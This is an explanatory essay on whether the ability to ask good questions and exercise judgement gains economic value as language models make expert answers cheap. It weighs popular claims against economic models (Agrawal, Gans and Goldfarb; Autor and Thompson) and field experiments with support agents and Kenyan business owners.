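# Does Knowing How to Think Gain Value When Language Models Make Expert Knowledge Cheap?

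## The claim that thinking gains value as answers get cheap

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In a few seconds, for free or for the price of a monthly subscription, they will explain a clause in a lease, a blood-test result or a software fault. Until recently, people who wanted an answer fitted to their own case usually had to pay someone with years of training. Many writers on work and education are hopeful about this change. They argue, as others did long before the technology existed, that if expert answers cost almost nothing, the people who do well will be those who know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one and can reason about matters too big to look up.

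### Where the claim comes from

Kevin Kelly, who helped start *Wired* magazine, made the claim in the mid-2000s in *When Answers Are Cheap*, an essay on his blog The Technium. The essay is undated, so its date is inferred from two other sources. When Kelly gave a talk in 2010 on his book *What Technology Wants*, the host said that he had been posting such ideas for six years, so the blog began in about 2004. In February 2005, in the thread *Mention in "Cool Tools"*, members of the web forum MetaFilter discussed a review in which Kelly praised the forum's question page for raising questions that readers had not known they wanted to ask, a remark he also makes in the essay.

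Kelly started from Google and imagined "perfect search", a service that gives an immediate answer to any question. To find out what life with it would be like, he hired a human researcher to look up whatever he asked. He found that each answer led to three to five new questions, while he had limited time to take answers in. He concluded that people in such a world would look for the perfect question. He predicted that good questions "will cost more than good answers", and that people would earn money by asking them while machines did the answering.

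If every answer raises several questions, however, questions are more plentiful than answers, and plentiful things are usually cheap. In Kelly's account, attention is scarce, and so is the skill of picking the few questions that deserve it. His own example fits that reading better than it fits his prediction about prices. He had become addicted to reading questions on Ask MetaFilter, where nobody paid the people who posted them.

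Kelly had expressed a similar view in 1995, when he said that as information gets cheap, "learning what not to read or connect to becomes more valuable", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. In 2017 he applied the argument to AI in *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future*, an article for General Electric.

The version people in business now cite most readily comes from Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about technology platforms, and Marshall Van Alstyne, an information economist at Boston University. Choudary and Van Alstyne (2025) compare language models to the camera in *As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer*, an opinion article for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Photography made realistic pictures cheap, so painters such as Monet and Degas stopped competing on realism and took up light, colour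 and personal impression, which gave painting a new purpose. Choudary and Van Alstyne conclude that when something scarce becomes abundant, one should look for whatever has become scarce in its place. The analogy is a good one for the best painters, but it leaves out the portrait painters who made their living from likenesses and lacked the desire or talent to paint as Monet did.

In *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI* (April 2026), Nils Gilman, deputy editor of the magazine *Noema*, predicts a "judgment economy" in which employers reward people for sound decisions under uncertainty. He writes that a junior lawyer can draft a contract with flawless grammar and airtight risk language, but an AI model can do the same in minutes. He expects the money to go to the lawyer who foresees where a clause will cause political trouble and can negotiate a settlement that keeps the client's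 options open. As precedent, he cites work by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that as computers took over routine mental tasks such as bookkeeping, non-routine analysis and dealing with people gained in relative value. That finding is evidence for the pattern, but it comes from a period when computers could not do the non-routine analysis, and Gilman himself says that AI is now taking over tasks of that kind.

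Much of what Gilman praises is also something other than thinking. He expects the most valuable skills to be empathy, negotiation, persuasion and building trust. Those may well earn more in future, but that would not show that reasoning will too.

Writers on education have made the claim with fewer qualifications. Ben Wildavsky (2026), a visiting fellow at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, argued in the *Washington Monthly* that the big questions of the liberal arts can teach students to get good results from AI by "interrogating it rather than leaning on it". In Flux's interview with Gilman, *In the AI powered job market knowing what truth looks like* (2026), the host went further and said that human adjudication will become "more valuable than ever before" as knowledge of facts becomes a commodity.

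### The terms

A good is *commoditised* when many sellers offer it at a low and similar price, so that having it no longer sets anyone apart. Language models have mainly commoditised *codified* knowledge, which people have written down and others can look up, such as tax rules or the known side effects of a drug. *Tacit* knowledge comes with experience and is hard to put into words. For example, an experienced nurse may be able to tell that a patient is about to get worse but struggle to explain how. Tacit knowledge can become codified. Gilman reports that companies are now recording how their employees work to turn decades of experience into digital models.

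*Critical thinking* is careful, goal-directed thinking about what to believe or do, including weighing evidence and alternatives. *Judgement* here means only deciding what is worth doing and how much each outcome is worth, as distinct from predicting what will happen. A forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain is a prediction, but deciding whether to move a wedding indoors takes judgement, because it depends on how much the couple would mind a wet garden compared with the village hall. Gilman uses the word more loosely, to include taste and the handling of people.

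The claim depends on two more terms from economics, *complement* and *substitute*. If the price of ground coffee falls from £6 a bag to £3, people drink more coffee, so they buy more milk to put in it and less tea. Milk is a complement of coffee because people use them together, and tea is a substitute because coffee can replace it. When something gets cheaper, demand rises for its complements and falls for its substitutes. According to the popular argument, machine answers are a substitute for the experts who used to sell answers and a complement to people who ask and judge well, so cheaper answers reduce demand for the first group and raise it for the second.

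But a dairy that sells more milk cannot necessarily charge more for it. If other dairies can easily produce more, the price will hardly move. A complement must also be scarce for its price to rise much. Gilman quotes Hal Varian, formerly Google's chief economist, whose career advice was to offer "a scarce, complementary service to something that is getting ubiquitous and cheap".

### What makes a question large

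A *small question* is one whose answer can be checked and is either on record or follows from the record. Which common painkillers are unsafe with a given blood thinner is a small question, however important the answer is. Writers who say that people will move on to larger questions can mean three different things by "larger".

They can mean questions that are *hard*. The computer scientist Donald Knuth recently wrote up one such problem, which is to divide the links of a certain network into three round trips that each pass through every point exactly once. Anybody with patience can check a proposed solution for a small network, but finding a general rule is difficult. Gunnar Wolf's review of Choudary and Van Alstyne (2026) uses the case to show what an expert can do with a language model, which did the tiring part of the search. Knuth said he would have found one piece of the solution himself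 if he had looked carefully at 760 solutions to a small case.

A question can also be *novel*, meaning far from what anyone yet knows. Choudary and Van Alstyne give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who in the 1840s suspected that doctors were carrying some deadly matter from autopsies to women in childbirth and asked them to wash their hands. Pasteur's evidence that germs cause disease was still decades away, so Semmelweis couldn't look up the answer, although he could test his idea by counting deaths.

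Or the question can be *open-ended*, meaning it is unclear what would count as an answer. In 1948 engineers at Bell Labs were trying to reduce the noise on telephone lines, and everyone could tell when they had succeeded. Their colleague Claude Shannon asked what information is. He first had to decide what a good answer would look like, and he settled on a measure of how much uncertainty a message removes.

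The popular claim does not distinguish between these senses, and it may be true of one and false of another. Machines are well suited to hard questions with checkable answers because they can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, but open-ended questions have no such test. Kelly's questions about meaning rather than function are open-ended, as are the big questions that Wildavsky says draw young people to the liberal arts.

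### The argument step by step

Kelly, Choudary and Van Alstyne, and Gilman each supply part of an argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Machines answer expert factual questions at almost no cost.
2. Such answers are worth more to people who choose questions and judge answers well.
3. The attention that people save goes to larger questions.
4. Choosing and judging well is a general ability that people can learn apart from expert knowledge.
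5. Machines do not supply that ability as cheaply.
6. The ability stays scarce, and people who use the machines can still acquire it.

Therefore the ability earns more.

Step 1 is the safest. Free accounts on the main chatbots answer questions about tax law or medicine that once required a paid appointment, and both Gilman's contract and Knuth's network involve much more than looking things up. The price of getting an answer has collapsed, but the cost of relying on one has fallen less because somebody may still have to check it.

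The writers disagree about how good the models' answers are, which affects why judgement should gain value under step 2. Kelly had correct answers in mind, while Choudary and Van Alstyne describe answers that are immediate and plausible but "not necessarily correct". They cite a study in which AI help raised the productivity of call-centre workers, whose questions have clear answers, by 14 per cent on average. They also cite a field experiment in Kenya, where the right answer depends on the situation, and conclude from it that AI advice might cut an inexperienced entrepreneur's profits by 10 per cent. If answers are reliably correct, nobody needs to judge them, and people only have to choose the questions. If they are merely plausible, it is worth paying someone to catch the errors for as long as the errors continue. So as language models become more accurate, they get closer to what Kelly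 had in mind, and Choudary and Van Alstyne have less reason to value a careful reader. Economists have built formal models of when cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable, and their results also depend on such details.

The claim's defenders disagree about step 3, that the attention people save goes to larger questions. Kelly found that answers made him ask more. Choudary and Van Alstyne think that fluent answers make people ask less: "When an answer feels good enough, we tend to stop asking." Both accounts are impressions. The conclusion about pay doesn't depend on this step, which supports a separate claim about where human attention will go. A law firm may pay more for someone who spots the bad clause even if everyone watches television in the hours they save, and a person who spends those hours on philosophy may earn nothing from it.

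Choudary's own writing gives reason to doubt step 4, the claim that choosing and judging well is a general ability people can learn apart from expert knowledge. In his earlier post, *When answers get cheap, good questions are the new scarcity* (2025), Choudary calls the ability to keep asking the right questions "the only thing that matters" and says that advantage lies in navigating what one does not know. The December article with Van Alstyne adds a section arguing that curiosity is not enough and that good questions need strong theory, which helps a person see what ought to happen and whether a plausible answer makes sense. Wolf reads the article as saying that a user needs a good working knowledge of the subject. Knuth's case supports this, since few people without his background could have set the problem or recognised the solution. Gilman is also divided, calling deep specialisation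 a risk but saying that people will need enough hands-on experience to have good judgement in their field.

If good questions come mainly from people who know a subject well, then easy access to answers makes experts who ask good questions more valuable, and a student who skips the expertise to learn "how to think" is making a mistake. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether critical thinking is a general skill.

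For step 5, that machines do not supply the ability as cheaply, the defenders rely mostly on how current systems work. In his newsletter Humane Ingenuity, the historian Dan Cohen calls the popular chatbots "mostly answer-machines", which companies design to respond and which seem poorly suited to prompting people towards new research questions. Gilman compares white-collar work with truck driving. Researchers who watched drivers closely found that they also deal with broken engines, warehouse managers and thieves, and Gilman expects lawyers and doctors to keep the equivalent work. But he repeatedly adds "(yet)" to his statements about what AI cannot do, and he admits at the end of the essay that progress may overtake them. Cohen's point also depends on current design, which companies can change. Recent results on hard problems bear on whether AI systems already choose good problems and judge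 results well.

The two halves of step 6 work against each other. If people can easily acquire the ability while using the machines, many will, and it will not stay scarce. If it stays scarce because few can acquire it, the higher pay goes to those who already have it. Gilman worries about the second outcome because junior staff have always learned judgement by watching senior people at work, and he expects AI to remove junior jobs first. He asks whether senior people will use AI in ways that deny younger workers the opportunities they had themselves. In that case, people with good judgement could be paid more, but advice to develop it would be useless to most of the young people who hear it.

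### Three meanings of "value"

The claim that thinking will gain value can mean that it will be better paid, that it will contribute more to output, or that the ability will be worth more to the person who has it. One of these can rise while another falls, and people who make the popular argument tend to prove one and then conclude another.

Suppose a law firm's clients want 100 contracts a week. A lawyer who drafts and checks by hand finishes five, so the firm employs twenty lawyers. Now a machine writes the drafts, and a lawyer who only checks them can finish twenty. An hour of good checking yields four times as many finished contracts as an hour of the old work, so the skill has become much more useful. But the firm needs only five lawyers. The other fifteen can check just as well and would accept less money to do it, so the wage falls.

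The outcome changes if cheaper contracts bring in more clients. At 400 contracts a week, the firm needs all twenty lawyers again. Above that, it has to compete for good checkers, and their pay rises unless new ones are easy to train. Gilman assumes something like this when he says that the human part of the work will become more valuable as AI increases the volume of output. He gives no evidence of how much demand will grow, though he does consider a bad outcome, in which well-paid office workers end up stocking shelves while the owners of the AI keep the difference.

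Thinking well benefits a person whatever the market pays for it. It helps them weigh conflicting medical advice about a parent, or work out what they think before a vote. Kelly allows for this at the end of his essay, where he imagines that the ability to think about meaning and wholes will be valuable "for itself and as a way to keep the answers coming". Much of the case for a liberal education has always rested on this personal benefit, and that part would survive a fall in wages. Wildavsky says that colleges need not force students to choose between career preparation and the life of the mind, which for a student borrowing to pay the fees is also a promise about pay.

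## When cheap answers raise the value of judgement

Cheap answers are supposed to be worth more to people who choose questions and judge answers well. This claim treats cheap answers and judgement as complements, and economists can model the conditions under which it would be true. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb did so in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), nearly five years before ChatGPT appeared. They treat AI as a cheap source of prediction, which they define as any use of known information to produce new information, so a diagnosis counts as a prediction. They then ask what a person must add to make a prediction useful.

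### Knowing the facts and knowing the stakes

Agrawal and colleagues use the example of credit-card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse each payment on a customer's card. It approves payments it knows are genuine and refuses those it knows are fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse a genuine payment or approve a fraudulent one. Agrawal and colleagues call working this out judgement.

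Suppose a system puts the chance that a payment is fraudulent at 15 per cent, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank £200. If refusing an honest customer costs £20 in goodwill, approving the payment loses £30 on average and refusing it loses £17, so the bank should refuse. If honest customers leave when refused, and each one costs the bank £50, refusing loses £42.50 on average, so the bank should approve even though the predicted chance of fraud is the same.

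But if the system became accurate enough to always be certain, the bank would never have to weigh the two mistakes, so nobody would need to know what they cost. Better prediction makes judgement unnecessary wherever people already know what to do once the facts are clear.

In their formal model, Agrawal and colleagues therefore look at a harder case, in which people don't know what to do even when they know the facts. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the *state*, the facts that matter to the decision. She uses prediction to learn the state and judgement, which takes time, to work out the risky action's payoff in that state.

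Suppose a shopkeeper makes £10 a day from her usual stock. She could switch to a new line that makes £14 a day if it suits the summer and nothing if it does not. The summer is equally likely to be wet or dry, and until she thinks it through she gives the new line an even chance of suiting either kind. The new line would make £7 a day on average, so she keeps her usual stock. A perfect weather forecast would not help her on its own, because she still would not know whether the new line sells in that weather.

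Now suppose that she can think it through at no cost but has no forecast. There is one chance in four that the line suits both kinds of summer, and then she switches. Otherwise she doesn't, because switching would average £7 at best. Her average is £11. With a forecast as well, she only has to work out whether the line suits the coming summer, and her average rises to £12. Thinking adds £1 without the forecast and £2 with it, so in this example the machine's forecast doubles the value of judgement.

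Thinking usually has a drawback, though. In the model, it causes a delay that reduces the payoff. The table applies the paper's formulas to the shop.

| Share of the payoff left after thinking about one kind of summer | Best average without a forecast | Best average with a forecast | What the forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £10.00 | £10.00 | nothing |
| 90% | £10.00 | £10.80 | £0.80 |
| 94% | £10.00 | £11.28 | £1.28 |
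| 100% | £11.00 | £12.00 | £1.00 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. The top row shows why they add the condition. Thinking is so slow there that the shopkeeper doesn't bother, so the forecast doesn't help her. Their proof also includes a limit at the other end, which they leave out of their summary. When judgement is already very easy, making it easier still reduces what a forecast adds, as in the bottom row. A quick thinker can work out what to do in both summers in advance, so she loses little by not knowing which will come. The forecast is therefore worth most to somebody who finds the judgement fairly hard but can manage it.

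Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can judge. Their reason in 2018 was that AI had no way to find out what people want, beyond simple experiments in closed settings. That may have changed, but even then they did not think that judgement would always stay with people. Once somebody has worked out the best action for a given situation, a programmer can write it into a machine. They argue that self-driving cars are possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation, and the hard part was recognising the situation.

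They speculate that machines would take the common situations, because people have long known what to do in them, and the rarest ones, where nobody can do better than a default. People would judge the cases in between. Better prediction brings more cases into that middle group and so creates work for human judges, but it also lets others study what those judges decide and program it. Gilman's report of companies recording how their employees work sounds like an early form of this. A person's judgement could become more valuable for a few years and then be built into the software.

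The extra value may also go to someone other than the expert whose answers have become cheap. Agrawal and colleagues discuss radiologists, who examine a scan and tell another doctor what it probably shows. A machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Someone then has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer. The paper leaves open whether that person should be the radiologist, a doctor further along the chain or someone in a new job that combines several specialities.

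In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) conclude that not all human judgement will complement AI. They distinguish between spotting hidden opportunities, which make a risky action better than it looks, and spotting hidden costs, which make it worse. Suppose a bank rejects small firms unless it is confident they will repay. When the bank cannot tell which firms will repay, a loan officer is useful for finding good reasons to lend. Once a machine can identify those firms, the bank lends to them by default, and the officer becomes useful for finding reasons to refuse. Better prediction has lowered the value of the first skill and raised the value of the second, although most people would call both good judgement.

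### Finding the next improvement

Seven years later, the same economists extended their analysis from prediction to any tool that helps people think. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), whose title borrows Steve Jobs's phrase for computers, divides a worker's ability into three parts. *Implementation skill* is how well they carry out the work, such as drawing a design or drafting a clause. *Opportunity judgement* is noticing what could be started or improved. *Payoff judgement* is knowing which action to take once the situation is clear.

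Take a designer who improves a product in rounds. In each round she notices something to improve with probability γ (the Greek letter gamma), which measures her opportunity judgement. If she notices something, she makes the change and gains M, which is the value of the change minus the cost of her effort. Then she looks again, and the first time that she finds nothing, she stops. Let V be the amount she can expect to gain from the whole process. With probability γ she gains M and is back where she started, with V still ahead of her:

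V = γ(M + V), and therefore V = γM/(1 − γ).

Suppose M is 1. A designer with γ = 0.5 can expect to make one improvement before she runs out of ideas, so V is 1. A designer with γ = 0.9 can expect to make nine, so V is 9. Then both get software that makes each change take less effort and turn out better, which raises M from 1 to 2. V rises from 1 to 2 for the weaker designer and from 9 to 18 for the stronger one, so the gap between them grows from 8 to 16.

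This is the best theoretical case for the popular claim. The software doubles both designers' output, and the one who is better at seeing what to do next gains nine times as much from it. But she also produced nine times as much before the software arrived. If pay follows output, both get a 100 per cent rise, and the relative reward for having good ideas doesn't change.

The result also assumes that γ stays the same when the tool arrives, as the economists acknowledge in a footnote. That is reasonable for drawing software, but people can ask a chatbot what to improve next. The footnote mentions that a tool might raise γ, but only to point out that the worker might then put in more effort overall. The last two rows of the table extend the paper's model to a tool that also helps with ideas.

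| | V for the weaker designer | V for the stronger designer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (γ = 0.5 and 0.9, M = 1) | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Tool raises M to 2 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Tool raises M to 2, and γ to 0.8 and 0.95 | 8 | 38 | 30 |
| Tool raises M to 2, and both γ to 0.95 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

If the tool brings both designers to γ = 0.95, both reach 38, far more than before, and the gap vanishes. But help with ideas doesn't always narrow the absolute gap. In the row above, the tool adds 30 percentage points to the weaker designer's chance of finding an improvement and only 5 to the stronger designer's, yet the gap grows to 30. This happens because V rises very steeply as γ gets close to 1. A designer with γ = 0.9 finds nine improvements on average, and one with γ = 0.95 finds nineteen. The relative gap does shrink, with the stronger designer producing just under five times as much as the weaker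 one instead of nine times as much.

The popular claim follows from this model only if people differ in opportunity judgement and the tool does not remove that difference. At least one past case fits. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Teodoridis of what happened when researchers got access to Microsoft's Kinect, a game-console accessory that made machine vision easy to use. Specialists in machine vision published less, and generalists who could see uses for the new tool benefited more. But these generalists were still trained scientists, and the Kinect could not suggest research projects.

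### Judging the result

Opportunity judgement is close to asking good questions, and in this model a better tool always makes it more valuable. Payoff judgement is close to judging the answers. The economists' example is a writer deciding whether a draft serves its purpose. A better tool makes payoff judgement more valuable only under a certain condition.

They explain it with a doctor who has to diagnose a patient and then know how to treat what she finds. A correct diagnosis is useless to a doctor who doesn't know the treatment, so more accurate diagnoses are worth most to doctors who know many treatments. But a diagnostic tool may not make diagnoses more accurate, because it also changes how hard the doctor works. The tool handles the easy part of the diagnosis, so an extra ten minutes of her own effort improves the result less than it used to, and she puts in less. Payoff judgement gains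 value only if diagnoses become more accurate despite the lower effort.

Suppose a doctor working alone spends half an hour on each patient and gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right. With the tool she spends two minutes and gets 85 per cent right. This may be sensible, since she saves 28 minutes per patient for a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth £100 if she can treat the condition, and ignore any harm from treating the wrong one. A course that teaches her to treat another 10 per cent of patients is then worth £9 a patient without the tool and £8.50 with it. So the tool, though a good one, has made her knowledge of treatments slightly less valuable.

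This cannot happen in the economists' simple version of the diagnosis example, because they can prove that accuracy rises. In their general model, accuracy can rise or fall, so theory alone does not settle whether judging answers becomes more valuable. That depends on how much effort people still make when a machine has already given them a plausible answer.

### Why gaps may shrink before they grow

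Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to study how a steadily improving tool affects inequality between workers. They assume that each worker's pay equals the value they produce.

If two workers notice opportunities equally often but one is twice as skilled at carrying out the work, the skilled worker might produce £100 without a tool and the other £50. In the economists' formulas, the amount a tool adds per opportunity is inversely proportional to skill, so a tool that adds £25 for the skilled worker adds £50 for the less skilled one. They then produce £125 and £100, which halves the gap between them. If instead both workers have the lower skill level but one finds twice as many opportunities, they again start at £100 and £50, but the same tool raises their output to £200 and £100, which doubles the gap.

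In real workplaces, people differ both in their skill at carrying out the work and in their judgement. While the tool is weak, most of the inequality comes from differences in skill, and the tool reduces it. As the tool takes over more of the work, skill matters less and the remaining gap comes from differences in judgement. Each further improvement to the tool widens that gap, so inequality rises again.

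The economists prove this only for one convenient set of formulas, and only when workers differ much more in skill than in opportunity judgement. If workers differ mainly in judgement, inequality rises from the start, which is how the economists interpret the effect of computers. They think AI may be in its early phase, because most studies within firms find that it helps weaker workers more. They also warn that researchers who list a job's tasks and ask which ones AI could do will describe only the early phase, since judgement rarely appears on such lists.

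The later rise in inequality, like the designers' growing gap, depends on the assumption that the tool does not affect opportunity judgement. With these formulas, the fall in effort exactly cancels the tool's help, so the success rate and the value of payoff judgement stay the same, and all of the widening comes from opportunity judgement. If AI tools become good at suggesting what to do next, this later rise may never happen.

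The economists also conclude that better tools may make firms less keen to automate a job completely. A fully automatic system has to work with judgement that somebody fixed in advance, whereas a person can adapt. In their formula, a slightly lower chance of noticing each opportunity greatly reduces the total value. If a person finds the next improvement with probability 0.9 and a machine does so 90 per cent as often, the machine's γ is 0.81. Even if each improvement is worth the same, the person's whole process is worth 9 and the machine's about 4.3.

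This finding depends on two assumptions that favour the person. First, the formula caps a machine's judgement at the human level. Second, when the technology improves, the person's tool gets better but the automatic system does not. In practice the same new language model would usually go into both, so the finding that progress protects human judgement comes largely from how the economists set up the comparison.

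### Which part of the job the machine takes

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology look at whole occupations and who can enter them, rather than at individual workers using a tool. They start from the fact that a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need much more training than others. A worker has to be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so the most demanding of these determines who can have the job. When machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder to enter and pay rises, whereas when they take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

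Their main example compares two kinds of clerk who did similar routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Software took over most of the simple bookkeeping and left them with the difficult discrepancies. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Computers and handheld scanners took over the record-keeping and pricing, which had been the skilled part, and left them with the counting and stocking.

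| United States | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned almost 50% more than inventory clerks.

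Accounting clerks are a good precedent for the popular claim that thinking gains value. Machines took over the mechanical part of their work, and the people who could do the thinking that remained earned much more. But the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. Their total earnings, calculated as jobs multiplied by hourly pay, were about 5 per cent lower in 2018 than in 1980, while those of inventory clerks more than doubled. Thinking gained value for the clerks who stayed, but not for the people who would have had the job in an earlier generation.

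Two occupations are weak evidence, and online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work. Autor and Thompson therefore tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They scored each task by the words in its official description, treating rare words that belong to one field as a sign of specialised knowledge. They then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost easy tasks tended to rise in pay and fall in employment, while the opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) estimate that wages rise by 18 per cent when the expertise a job requires rises by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread).

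The essay applies the idea to AI. Writing simple code is a chore for senior software engineers, so they gain by handing it to AI and spending the time on design. Junior engineers are paid for writing that code, so Autor and Thompson expect beginners' pay to fall, perhaps while more people enter the field. Diagnosis is among the most expert things that doctors do. If machines do it well, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners, who have less training, may earn more by taking on work that the rules used to reserve for doctors.

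The medical case runs against the popular claim, because finding the answer was the hard part. In this framework, cheap answers can raise a profession's pay only if the remaining judgement is harder to qualify for than the knowledge the machine has replaced. That is plausible for a lawyer planning a complicated lawsuit, but less so where judgement means knowing how much an outcome matters, because ordinary people are often the best judges of that. A patient choosing between two treatments knows better than any doctor how much she would mind the side effects. Cheap predictions may let her decide with less professional help, which is good for her but doesn't raise anyone's pay.

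The order in which machines take over tasks also matters. In their formal model, Autor and Thompson assume that automation moves from less expert to more expert tasks, and that machines never take over the generic tasks anyone can do, such as greeting customers. They say the framework allows other orders, and their essay describes a case where the order was reversed. Amazon's warehouse systems first took over the thinking and left workers the carrying. Now the company is bringing in robots to carry things too, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

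### Time, demand and the price of the machine

When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker also has more time for the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect using the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, in which one weak part lowers the value of the whole product. The theory is named after the type of seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a lawyer splits 40 hours on a case equally between reviewing documents and planning strategy. If the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the case is the two qualities multiplied together, the case is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If a machine can review the documents exactly as well as she did, she can spend all 40 hours on strategy, and the case is worth 20 × 40 = 800. In Agglomerations' essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist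 who can spend longer on difficult diagnoses after a machine takes over routine triage.

Workers' income can rise this way even when the machine is no better than they were at the task it took. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that estimates of job losses are too high if they just add up the tasks AI could do. The effect occurs only if some essential task remains for the person and more time spent on it produces better work. It is therefore more likely in large, difficult cases than in small ones, where the answer is right or wrong and a second hour of thought adds nothing.

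These gains raise a worker's pay only if customers want the extra output, and the law firm's clients wanted only 100 contracts a week. Autor and Thompson rule that case out by assuming that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy so much more of what it makes that its share of total output rises. They concede in a footnote that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because fewer of them could do all the accounting anyone wanted. Agrawal and colleagues model one worker at a time, and in their model the price of a design does not fall when every designer can produce twice as many.

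The argument fails if machines can also do the judging, however much demand there is. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI complements some workers and is a perfect substitute for others. As AI spreads, the first group gains relative to the second, whose wage falls with the price of AI. If a program can check a contract for £3 as well as a lawyer can, no client will pay a lawyer £4 to check it, however much skill the checking takes.

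## Who gains most from AI help in experiments

Economic theory does not settle whether AI help does more for people who are weak at the work or for people who choose well. Researchers have measured the effects of AI help on support agents, small-business owners and people answering test questions, and the results differ sharply by setting.

### Where weaker workers gained most

The best-known result comes from technical support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by text chat for a large American software company. A tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Managers decided when each agent got it, so the rollout was not randomised.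 The researchers compared the change in each agent's results with the change among colleagues who did not yet have the tool. The effects were similar in an earlier pilot, in which the company gave the tool to about half of some 50 agents, chosen at random.

With the tool, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction over the previous three months. The lowest fifth improved by 36 per cent. The top fifth got no faster, solved a slightly smaller share of problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

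The tool's makers had trained it on the company's own chats and marked those handled by its best agents. These agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. The tool seems to have passed on some of these habits, since weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. So in this case, a machine could partly learn the skill of asking good questions from old conversations and suggest it to beginners, although the popular argument expects that skill to stay scarce.

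The best agents had little to learn from advice that came largely from their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept a reply instead of thinking of a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also contains evidence that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

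Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies of business writing, programming, law exams and management consulting in which lower-skilled people also gained most. The consultants used GPT-4, which improved their work on tasks within its abilities but could make it worse on others. All of these results concern output. The software company's data did not include wages, so they cannot show whether the pay gap narrowed too.

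### Where stronger people gained most

Running a small business involves a much wider range of decisions. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan business owners in 2023, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. They randomly assigned each owner either a WhatsApp assistant running on GPT-4 or a standard business guide. The assistant answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions. Only one owner later mentioned using the guide. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed all the owners four times about their revenue and profit.

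The assistant made no detectable difference on average, but this average combined a loss for some owners with a probable gain for others. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners who started with below-median results do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who started above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The gain is less certain than the loss, because its range of plausible values in the working paper just includes zero. Choudary and Van Alstyne, who cite this experiment in their case for good questions, describe the owners who did worse as inexperienced. But Otis and colleagues sorted owners by revenue and profit, and the median owner in the whole sample had been in business for only a year.

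To find out why the groups diverged, Otis and colleagues analysed the 4,810 messages that owners sent. Stronger and weaker owners asked a similar number of questions on similar topics, and received similar advice. The researchers trained a program to guess an owner's group from the questions alone, and it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and weaker and stronger owners acted on different ones. When weaker owners described recent changes to their business, 39 per cent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Cutting prices reduces income unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding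 another source of power during blackouts.

This supports the claim that easily available answers are worth more to people who can judge them. The owners who gained and the owners who lost had asked much the same things, so it does not support the idea that asking good questions explains who gained.

Even the evidence about judging is indirect, because revenue and profit depend on savings and location as well as on good decisions. An owner with savings can buy gaming accessories to rent out, while one without may be able to do little except lower prices. Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation only after seeing the results, and they say they do not know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better.

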